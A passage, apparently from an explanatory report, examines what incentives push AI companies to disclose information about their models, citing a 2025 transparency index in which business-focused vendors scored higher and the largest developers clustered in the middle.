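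Business customers provide the best evidence that disclosure is rewarded. In the 2025 Index, four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so wants to know about its training data, tests and safeguards. IBM appeals to this concern in its advertising by contrasting its models with ones trained on pirated data.

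Four companies are too few to prove much, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. The companies that sell to businesses may also have had fewer secrets to protect. Even so, their behavior fits the experience of the small vendor that found sharing more led to better opportunities with governments.

The evidence about hiring is weaker. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A company might therefore publish a good framework partly to attract researchers who care about safety, but this does not show how many of them choose an employer because of its framework.

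Investors do not seem to have demanded much public transparency. When Wan and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI was the world's most valuable private company despite a transparency score of 35. Anthropic scored 46 and was among the fastest-growing technology companies in history. It met nearly every criterion OpenAI did and several more, so greater openness was at least compatible with rapid growth.

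Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. A developer with those incentives would publish about as much as its main rivals, and might publish less if they did.
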